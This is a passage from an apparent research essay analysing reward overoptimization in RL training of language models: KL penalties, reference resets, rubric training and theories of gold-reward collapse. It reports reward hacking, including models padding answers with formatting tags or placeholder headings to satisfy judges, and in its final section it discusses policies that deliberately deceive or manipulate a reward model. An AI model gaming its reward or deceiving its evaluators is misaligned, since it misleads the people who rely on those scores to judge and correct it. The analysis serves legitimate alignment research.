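Other papers have found that some penalty helps. *Scaling Up RL*, from NVIDIA, argues that the case for removing it often applies to base models with no earlier fine-tuning. NVIDIA started from a model that could already reason coherently and kept a penalty coefficient λ of 0.0001 for stability. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that the same coefficient prevented this. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty, but its reasoning later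 got worse. It did better on general benchmarks with the penalty.

The usual estimator may explain how such a small coefficient can matter. Let r be a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both estimate KL as

r − log r − 1.

When this term is part of the loss, it pushes a sampled token's log-probability up with strength λ(r − 1). If the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of one in a million but the reference gave 10%, r is 100,000. With a λ of 0.0001, the push is then about 10, compared with about 1 from a typical GRPO reward. If the policy has made a token much more likely than it was under the reference, r is close to 0 and the push back down is at most 0.0001. The penalty therefore barely resists increases in a token's probability, but it can push hard when the policy samples a token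 that the reference favored and the policy has made very unlikely. This follows from the formula, but neither paper tested it as an explanation.

### Converting logged KL to KL per response

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*, report both KL and accuracy on held-out mathematics problems. They used GRPO to train a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from three starting points: the base model, a version fine-tuned with an existing method called DFT, and a version fine-tuned with their own method, ProFit, which trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns fairly high probability.

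The table multiplies logged KL by response length, which assumes the logged value is a per-token average. OlympiadBench is a set of competition problems.

| Starting point | Logged KL at the end | Response length (tokens) | KL per response (nats) | OlympiadBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 0.17 | 6,400 | about 1,090 | about 21% |
| DFT | below 0.05 | 7,100 | below 355 | about 21% |
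| ProFit | below 0.05 | over 8,000 | up to about 400 | 24.3% |

Liu and colleagues don't say which KL estimator they use or how they average the KL, but their response lengths make a per-response figure very unlikely. By Pinsker's inequality, which Lin and colleagues use in their analysis, two policies with a KL of K can differ by at most √(K/2) in the probability of any event. For 0.05 nats, the maximum difference is about 16 percentage points. The ProFit run's average response grew from about 1,400 tokens to over 8,000. If at most 16% of the probability had moved, an average increase of 6,600 tokens would require some responses longer than 41,000 tokens. The highest token limit Liu and colleagues give for their evaluations is 32,768.

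The order of averaging also matters. Some software averages KL over the tokens of each response and then over responses. Suppose half the responses have 2,400 tokens and half have 10,400, for an average of 6,400. If the short ones drift by 0.04 nats per token and the long ones by 0.30, the logged KL is 0.17 and the true KL per response is 1,608 nats. If the two drift values are swapped, the logged KL is still 0.17 but the true KL is 568 nats. Multiplying the logged KL by the average length gives the exact KL per response only if the software pools all tokens before averaging.

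Even 568 nats is past the 403 nats at which gold reward is predicted to fall to zero if α/β is 3. The run from the base model, at about 1,090 nats, would be past the predicted zero for any α/β below 3.5. Yet that run ended with 53.1% accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Earlier in the paper, the base model scored 7.3% on the same problems before this training, though the settings may have differed.

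That run was not healthy, however, because its entropy collapsed and then rebounded above 6. If the unit is nats per token, this is as random as choosing evenly among 400 tokens at every step. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a failure to settle on a stable policy. In their main evaluations, they let Qwen3 models choose only from the 20 most likely tokens. If they did the same here, that would have removed much of the randomness during testing. The run from the ProFit model is better evidence, because its entropy stayed low and it reached 57.3% on the same 500 problems. But "below 0.05" is only an upper limit on its KL, and the run started from a fine-tuned model that had already moved away from the base model.

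Long responses can reach the predicted zero in gold reward with very little KL per token. At an α/β of 3, this takes an average of 0.063 nats per token over 6,400 tokens, or 0.006 over 65,536. In the yes/no model, 0.006 nats is slightly more than the KL from moving a 50/50 split to 55/45.

Some runs stay far below these levels. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to write accurate long answers. Its KL levels off at around 0.005 and its response length at around 700 tokens. If the KL figure is also a per-token average, the KL per response is about 3.5 nats, well below any of the peaks considered so far.

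### Reference resets

Even a correctly converted KL can be much lower than the policy's KL from the initial policy if developers replace the reference policy during training. The software then measures KL from a newer model, so the logged value restarts at zero although the policy is as far from the initial policy as before.

DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which divides the run into 26 segments. DeepSeek's main account of training gives the KL penalty but not the KL the run reached, so the table shows what different logged values would imply if every segment ended at the same KL per response.

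| Logged KL at the end of each segment (nats) | Total if the KLs add | Total if d adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 68 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 406 |
| 1 | 26 | 676 |
| 10 | 260 | 6,760 |

As with repeated rounds of reward model training, the segments' d values add if each segment continues in the same direction, and their KLs add if the directions are unrelated. If the direction stayed the same, R1-Zero could have passed 403 nats without its logged KL ever exceeding 0.6 nats per response.

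The yes/no model shows the same effect. Training first raises the probability of yes from 50% to 75%, a KL of 0.131 nats. After the reference policy is reset, training raises the probability from 75% to 95%, which the software logs as 0.144 nats. The true KL from the initial policy is 0.495 nats, between the 0.275 from adding the two KLs and the 0.549 from adding the two values of d and squaring the sum. The true KL can also fall outside this range. It can be smaller if the policy moves back toward its starting point, and it can be larger because √KL is not a true distance.

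Wang and colleagues found that models trained with verifiable rewards changed roughly linearly, which gives the larger totals some support. But R1-Zero's responses became much longer during training, so equal segments are only a rough model.

*Scaling Up RL* reports more about quality than about KL. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs and tracked the model's scores on held-out problems. Near the end of the first run, training became unstable and the scores fell. The researchers reset the reference policy and the optimizer, then continued with the same settings, and the scores improved again. Later they added new data, penalized responses that failed to stop, and allowed longer responses. The final model's average accuracy was 14.7% higher than the initial model's in mathematics and 13.9% higher in coding.

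If the first decline had meant the model was past a peak fixed by its distance from the initial policy, moving further away should have made it worse. The model's recovery is evidence against that explanation, although resetting the optimizer may have contributed to the recovery. The researchers decided when to intervene using held-out problems that came partly from the final benchmarks, so the final scores may be somewhat inflated.

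In preference training, resets also did better than a weaker penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested gradually lowering λ while keeping the original reference. This beat a fixed λ but didn't match the resets. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference to prevent any single large drift while a model learns to shorten its reasoning. This keeps KL from the latest reference small but lets the total build up.

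### What reverse KL fails to show

Training runs report reverse KL, which puts the trained policy first. Forward KL puts the reference policy first, so it averages over responses sampled from the reference policy. The difference matters when the trained policy stops using some of the reference policy's approaches.

Suppose a reference policy uses ten approaches to a problem equally often, and training makes it use one almost always. The table shows both divergences as the other nine approaches become rarer.

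| Probability left on each of the other nine | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 | 10.1 |

Reverse KL can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, in this example, so the policy can lose nine approaches almost completely while the logged KL barely changes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar. In its model of training, a policy without KL regularization collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

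Huang and colleagues studied this loss of variety in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it with DAPO until accuracy on AIME 2024 began to fall, although the reward on training questions was still rising. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference for a KL penalty with weight λ. With λ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell after a short delay. With λ at 1, it stayed flat. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

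After 100 steps, stronger penalties had greatly reduced reverse KL but reduced forward KL much less. Huang and colleagues conclude that the policy had narrowed to shortcuts that worked on the training questions. These divergences are measured relative to the best checkpoint, so they don't show how far the model was from its initial policy.

The estimator in their main experiments, r − log r − 1, measures reverse KL, but its average gradient at each token is that of forward KL, because weighting the policy's own tokens by r is equivalent to sampling them from the reference. Those experiments alone therefore can't show that reverse KL caused the failure. They repeated the experiment with ½(log r)², which does give the reverse-KL gradient at each token, and saw the same pattern, so the failure doesn't depend on which of the two estimators is used. Both estimators also give almost no signal for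 tokens that the policy almost never samples.

To remedy this, they added a correct response from the reference policy to each group and adjusted the training objective to match. After 200 more steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 37.1% to 43.0%. They chose checkpoints by AIME 2024 accuracy, but accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose, from 15.2% to 18.1%. The method also improved a checkpoint that had already declined. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) has a similar aim and penalizes forward KL, which keeps training the model on the reference's solutions.

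The first decline therefore did not follow automatically from how far the policy had moved. It was also closer to overfitting than to overoptimization of a learned reward, since the check was just as accurate on the test questions. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model trained to write code that a program can prove correct. Late in training, the model's reward kept improving on training problems but not in the same way on held-out ones.

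### Whether the curves apply to verifiable rewards

One reading of the high KLs is that reasoning models have already passed the predicted collapse point without collapsing. If Liu and colleagues' KLs are per-token averages, the run from the base model went far beyond the zeros of about 74 and 200 nats that OpenAI's and Wolf and colleagues' results suggest, and still solved more than half of its test problems. R1-Zero, whose accuracy rose fivefold, could have gone further still, because small logged KLs over 26 segments can add up to thousands of nats. Unless α/β was above 3.5 in the first case, the equation predicts a worse model at that KL, but training did not produce one.

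The other reading is that the curves never applied. Gao and colleagues fitted them to policies trained against learned reward models, and their equation does not adjust for response length. Stiennon and colleagues' final 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer reached 14 nats over at most 48 tokens, or at least 0.29 nats per token. At that rate, the drift over 6,400 tokens would be about 1,870 nats. The run from the base model reached only about 1,090, so it had changed less per token than a successful summarizer.

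Getting more answers right also requires little KL. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) proves that, for any pass/fail criterion, restricting a policy to its passing responses makes it always pass with the smallest possible KL. For a problem that the initial policy solves once in 1,000 tries, this minimum is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. R1-Zero needed less because it didn't solve every problem. In the yes/no model, which treats each answer as right or wrong, raising accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% takes at least 0.96 nats per response on average.

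A KL of hundreds of nats would therefore come mostly from changes that a correct answer doesn't strictly require, such as different wording or longer reasoning. The model may still become more accurate through some of these changes, because a network can't simply filter its own responses for correct ones. But KL doesn't show which changes help.

The equation also has the wrong shape for a verifiable reward. If the check is accurate, the proxy and gold rewards are the same on the training questions, so optimizing the proxy can't lower the gold reward there. That would suggest a β of zero, and the equation would become a line that rises forever. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a curve that levels off makes more sense.

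The second reading is more convincing for correctness on the questions the check covers. The high KLs show that a large KL per response doesn't by itself ruin a model, but a policy trained against a learned reward model might not be able to go as far safely.

A verifiable reward is still a proxy for anything else that people want from a response. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek later rewarded keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, the model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and, once rewarded for length, padded some responses with extra formatting tags.

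Lin and colleagues found that correct answers can also come with worse reasoning. They first trained a model mostly on the final answers to medical questions, to imitate a model that had already seen its training questions, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. Test accuracy rose from 49.5% to 61.2%. But when a stronger model compared correct responses to the training questions from before and after reinforcement learning, it rated the later explanations worse. If the gold reward were the quality of the explanation, it would have fallen during this run even though accuracy rose.

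### Long runs against rubrics

For questions without a single checkable answer, reasoning-style training can use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written by developers. A language model judges how many of the criteria a response meets. This judge is imperfect, so the proxy reward again differs from the gold reward.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models for 600 steps with an inexpensive judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one graded responses to questions outside the training set. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

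Yang and colleagues track scores by training step, not by KL, but the step counts allow a rough comparison. If d grew in proportion to the number of steps, the science run ended at three times the d at which its score peaked. The equation predicts that gold reward at the end would be below the initial policy's by about 30% of the peak gain. A fall of 21.5 points from the peak would match this if the model had gained 16.6 points by then, so a run of this length could plausibly reach the collapse region.

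Smaller models did no better. The next table compares the stronger judge's best science score with its average over the last 200 steps.

| Model size | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 67.5% | 50.4% |

Late in the 8-billion-parameter science run, every response reached the length limit. Responses in the declining runs were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Each setting had only one run, and the stronger judge is itself a language model. Still, a constant bias in that judge could not make its score fall while the other judge's rose.

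When Yang and colleagues left a random half of the criteria out of the reward at each step, the 8-billion-parameter science run peaked slightly higher and then lost 16.4 points instead of 21.5. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports that win rates also peaked early and then fell quickly with simple rubrics, and that refining the rubrics with varied, high-quality responses delayed the fall.

A stronger KL penalty was less reliable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested coefficients from 0 to 0.04 in training with medical rubrics. As the coefficient rose to 0.01, the answers covered less of the rubric but became no more appropriate. If a stronger penalty only stopped a run earlier on its curve, it should have restored some quality to a run past its peak. Here, the proxy reward fell with no gain in quality.

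DeepSeek instead limited the number of steps that used learned preference rewards. The final reinforcement learning stage for its released R1 model lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 used these rewards, because DeepSeek had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

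## Whether theory requires gold reward to collapse

Few runs against a learned reward model have reached the KL where gold reward is predicted to return to zero, so predictions about what happens there depend on the choice of equation and on theories of why gold reward falls. None of these theories implies that gold reward must always collapse. Whether it does depends mainly on whether the responses with the highest proxy scores are worse than the initial policy's average response.

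### The choice of equation

Past their peaks, both fitted equations fall without limit as d grows, but a win rate can't go below 0%. Suppose people prefer the best checkpoint to the initial policy 70% of the time, a gain of 20 points over an even split. The reinforcement learning equation would then reach a 0% win rate at about 22 times the peak KL, and the best-of-n equation at about 8 times. Neither equation can hold beyond those points. However, their predicted gains return to zero earlier, at 7.4 and 4 times the peak KL respectively, so this limit doesn't rule out a collapse.

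A gold reward model has a lowest score too, because the number of responses up to a given length is finite. Gao and colleagues describe the β term as causing an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization. This is true of their equation, but not of any real gold model scoring responses with a length limit. With unlimited optimization against a fixed proxy, gold reward would approach the gold score of the response with the highest proxy score. That gold score could be above or below zero, and neither equation includes such an endpoint.

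Besides replacing log d with log(1 + d), Gao and colleagues tried a power law,

R = d(α − βd^γ),

where γ controls how quickly the loss grows. The slope is zero when d^γ = α/(β(1 + γ)), and gold reward returns to zero when d^γ = α/β. The zero-crossing KL is therefore (1 + γ)^(2/γ) times the peak KL. Setting γ to 1 gives the best-of-n equation. As γ approaches 0, the curve approaches the reinforcement learning equation, because (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d. Their best fits had small values of γ.

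| Equation | Zero-crossing KL divided by peak KL | Zero if the peak is at 20 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic in KL | 2 | 40 nats |
| Best-of-n equation (γ = 1) | 4 | 80 nats |
| Power law, γ = 0.5 | 5.1 | 101 nats |
| Power law, γ = 0.1 | 6.7 | 135 nats |
| Reinforcement learning equation | 7.4 | 148 nats |

With log(1 + d), the ratio rises from 4 toward 7.4 as α/β increases. The fits by Rafailov and colleagues, described earlier, are evidence against the quadratic in KL, but they can't distinguish a ratio of 4 from one of 7.4.

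They also fitted the reinforcement learning equation to win rates plotted against an estimate of forward KL, and saw a similar rise and fall. An equation that can fit this shape on two axes may just be flexible, so a good fit near the peak is weak evidence about what happens far beyond it. All three equations they compared keep falling after the peak, and they don't report testing one that dips and then levels off.

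### Shapes that best-of-n can produce

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that under best-of-n, average gold reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as n grows. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The result therefore allows gold reward to peak and decline but doesn't require it.

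As stated, their theorem covers any gold reward that is bounded and never negative, which is too general. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses in the bottom half by proxy score, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 up to the 99.99th percentile, and 0 above that. Average gold reward is 0.51 for a single sample, falls to 0.08 for the best of 5, rises to 0.94 for the best of 500, and falls to almost 0 for the best of 100,000, so it changes direction twice.

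The conclusion does hold if average gold reward changes direction at most once as proxy score rises. In that case, gold reward can't recover after its peak. It falls toward the average gold reward of the responses with the highest proxy scores, and it collapses only if that average is below the initial policy's.

### Errors independent of gold reward

Most theories treat the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. In the simplest case, described earlier, the gold reward and the error are independent and normally distributed. Suppose both have mean 0 and variance 1, and a response has a proxy score of 10. It might have a gold reward of 0 and an error of 10, or 5 of each. The probability density of a standard normal variable is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so the first combination has a density proportional to exp(−50) and the second to exp(−25), which makes the even split about 70 billion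 times as likely.

In general, if gold reward has variance σ² and the error has variance τ², a response with proxy score c has gold reward x with density proportional to

exp(−x²/2σ² − (c − x)²/2τ²).

For a given proxy score c, gold reward is normally distributed around cσ²/(σ² + τ²), so average gold reward keeps rising in proportion to proxy score, however much the proxy is optimized. Gao and colleagues show that the same formula holds approximately if the error isn't normal but stays within a narrow range.

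The result is very different if large errors are more common. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy and has a finite mean, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy.

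For example, suppose the initial policy's chance of a proxy score above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. It then scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that does so once in a thousand responses, but otherwise behaves the same, has an average proxy reward about 1.5 higher at a KL of 0.013 nats. A policy that instead scores above a million once in a million responses gets the same gain at 0.00003 nats.

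If gold reward is not heavy-tailed, its average must approach the initial policy's level as KL approaches zero. The policy can then have a huge proxy reward and no gain in gold reward, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". This differs from the failure the fitted curves predict, because the gain disappears at almost no KL and the model is no worse than it was at the start. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds them depends on how the training proceeds.

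For light-tailed errors, they prove nearly the opposite. Average gold reward grows without limit as λ falls to zero if the error and gold reward are independent and both light-tailed, gold reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. They find the same contrast for a policy that keeps only responses above a proxy threshold, under slightly stricter conditions on the tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form applies.

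If the proxy's errors are independent of gold reward, gold reward can't collapse, whatever the tails of the error distribution look like, at least under methods that favor responses purely by proxy score. If two groups of responses have the same distribution of errors but one has a gold reward a point higher, the better group's proxy scores are also a point higher, so a method that favors high proxy scores can't favor the worse group. Average gold reward therefore can't fall below the initial policy's. This argument covers best-of-n and the best policy under a KL penalty, but not training that damages a model in some other way.

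Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless measured gold rewards far below the initial policy's. If optimizing the proxy caused those drops, the proxy's errors can't have been independent of gold reward.

### Errors that depend on gold reward

Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the tails of reward model scores. They had the Starling 7B reward model score 16,000 responses from Llama 2 chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with light tails. If errors were light-tailed and independent, gold reward shouldn't have declined in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think it probably declined because responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

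One of their examples shows how much dependence can matter. Gold reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is zero unless gold reward is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The proxy is therefore correct on average at every level of gold reward, and its errors are light-tailed. The next table shows what happens when a policy keeps only responses whose proxy score is above a threshold.

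| Proxy threshold | KL (nats) | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 0.41 |

Gold reward rises, loses more than half of its gain, and then slowly recovers. A high threshold mostly selects mediocre responses with large positive errors, because excellent responses have no errors to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of gold reward at very high thresholds as 0, but it is 1, because a high enough threshold still favors the mediocre responses with gold rewards close to 1. Even with these errors, the proxy never makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

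Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) report in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that dependence between the goal and the error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. In the example above, dependence does change the outcome for average gold reward, which would grow without limit if the error were independent of the goal. Their result must therefore use a different measure of the effect or exclude this kind of dependence. They also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which overoptimization does occur.

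A real collapse needs a proxy that gives its highest scores to responses that are worse than average. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to a kind of gibberish that the initial policy writes once in a million responses. A fully optimized policy would write only that gibberish, and its KL divergence from the initial policy would be at least log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. The KL at which gold reward collapses here depends on how rare the gibberish was at the start, not on a smooth trend in earlier gold rewards, so a curve fitted to the first 8 nats might not predict the collapse.

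Collapse can also come from a quality the proxy leaves out. If a summary has to fit in 48 tokens and the proxy counts only the facts it covers, each extra fact may take space from the words that make the summary readable. Gao and colleagues compare the decline they found in gold reward to an earlier theoretical model of such omissions, where the loss is unbounded under certain conditions.

### A limit set by preference data

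Aouad and colleagues prove that gold reward can rise by at most σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}) with M comparisons, where p is the share of responses relevant to a prompt.

For the KL limit, they start from a policy that chooses responses without knowing their gold rewards. The gold reward R of its responses is then normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new policy is at most the KL plus the log of the average of exp(f) under the old one. They set f to t(R − μ), where t is any positive number. For a normal variable, the log of that average is t²σ²/2, so

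gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

This is smallest when t = √(2 × KL)/σ, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2 × KL).

The data limit holds at any KL because choosing a response that nobody compared gains nothing on average. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, no policy can gain more than about 5.2 standard deviations.

For that many comparisons, their rule of setting KL near log(pM) gives 12.6 nats if p is 1, and 5.7 nats if only one response in a thousand is relevant to each prompt. Both are below the 14 and 18 nats at which Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizers clearly beat their initial policies. These results are consistent with the bound, which limits the gain but doesn't imply a loss at higher KL. Some of the KL in reinforcement learning also comes from changes that don't affect reward, so training may need more than log(pM) nats to get the full benefit of the data.

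Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the limit by constructing a proxy that scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Average gold reward then equals average proxy reward for any policy that chooses using only those comparisons. Allowing more KL can't lower the best achievable proxy reward, so it can't lower gold reward either, and gold reward levels off.

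A proxy built this way gives every uncompared response the average score μ, but a trained reward model extrapolates from the responses it has seen and may score some uncompared ones very highly. In this theoretical model, moving to those responses would erase the policy's whole gain but wouldn't make it worse than the initial policy, because uncompared responses are average. With real text, though, most possible strings are much worse than what a competent initial policy writes, so if a policy is optimized toward arbitrary high scores, its gain is likely to end up well below zero.

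Their experiments don't test what happens far beyond the peak. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 300 response pairs for each of up to 1,000 prompts, then recorded the highest average gold reward that any n reached on 128 new prompts. The largest n, 8,192, corresponds to 8.0 nats, below the 12.6 nats that their rule allows for the full dataset.

They also tried noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences. The peak still grew roughly with √log M, although log M fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy. Gold scores weren't exactly normal either, since low scores stretched further from the average than high ones for four prompts they examined. The scaling therefore seems to hold even when the model's assumptions are only roughly true. But the peak could be the same height whether gold reward then plateaus or collapses, so these fits can't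 show which happens.

### Full optimization of a fixed objective

The strongest theoretical argument for a collapse comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully optimizes a fixed proxy for the outcomes people want. True reward lies between −1 and 1. They compare two starting points:

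- An agent that acts without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over.
- An agent that fully optimizes an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world in ways that people would hate.

They assume that the second does much worse, and ask how much information a proxy needs for full optimization to be safe. Let V be a minimum acceptable reward, no higher than what the uninformed agent achieves. Let ε be roughly the reward from optimizing an arbitrary objective, plus an allowance for how much it varies. Let a be the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. To achieve at least V, the proxy must carry at least

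(1/a) × [V log(V/ε) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

of information about what people want. The bracket is the KL between two yes/no distributions with probabilities V and ε.

With illustrative values of V = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison carries at most 1 bit, so 300,000 comparisons wouldn't be enough. A fully capable agent would then end up below V, and therefore worse than an agent that knew nothing.

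This does predict collapse, but applies less clearly to a model that writes single responses. A language model can produce any response to a given prompt, so if the outcome is just that response, a is 1 and the requirement falls to 2.3 bits. The large numbers come from outcomes that depend on an uncertain environment, such as the future behavior of a power grid that an agent manages.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value. They argue that generalization may not help much, but this assumes that an agent that can bring about one outcome in a group can bring about all of them.

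They also prove that some optimization can be safe. However tight the limit on a proxy's information, some proxy within that limit does better than the uninformed agent when optimized with a suitable KL penalty. This requires only that the best uninformed policies don't always turn out equally well. Together, the two theorems describe a rise followed by a fall below the starting point, much like the fitted curves. The theorems don't give the KL of the peak or the zero crossing, and their starting point is an uninformed agent, not a trained language model. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, which their theorem about fixed proxies doesn't cover.

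### Policies that manipulate the reward model

All of these theories treat the reward model's errors as fixed, and assume that optimization encounters them by selecting for high scores. A more capable policy might instead manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues, whose fitted curves don't cover this case, suggest that it could abruptly break the trends, and they advise caution in extrapolating from them.

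Reaching such a policy might not take a large KL, because a capable initial policy may already deceive a reward model occasionally. If it does so in one of every thousand responses, training it to do so every time takes a KL of only 6.9 nats. That is below OpenAI's estimated peak of about 10 nats, so gold reward could collapse before the KL where a curve fitted to weaker models predicts a peak.
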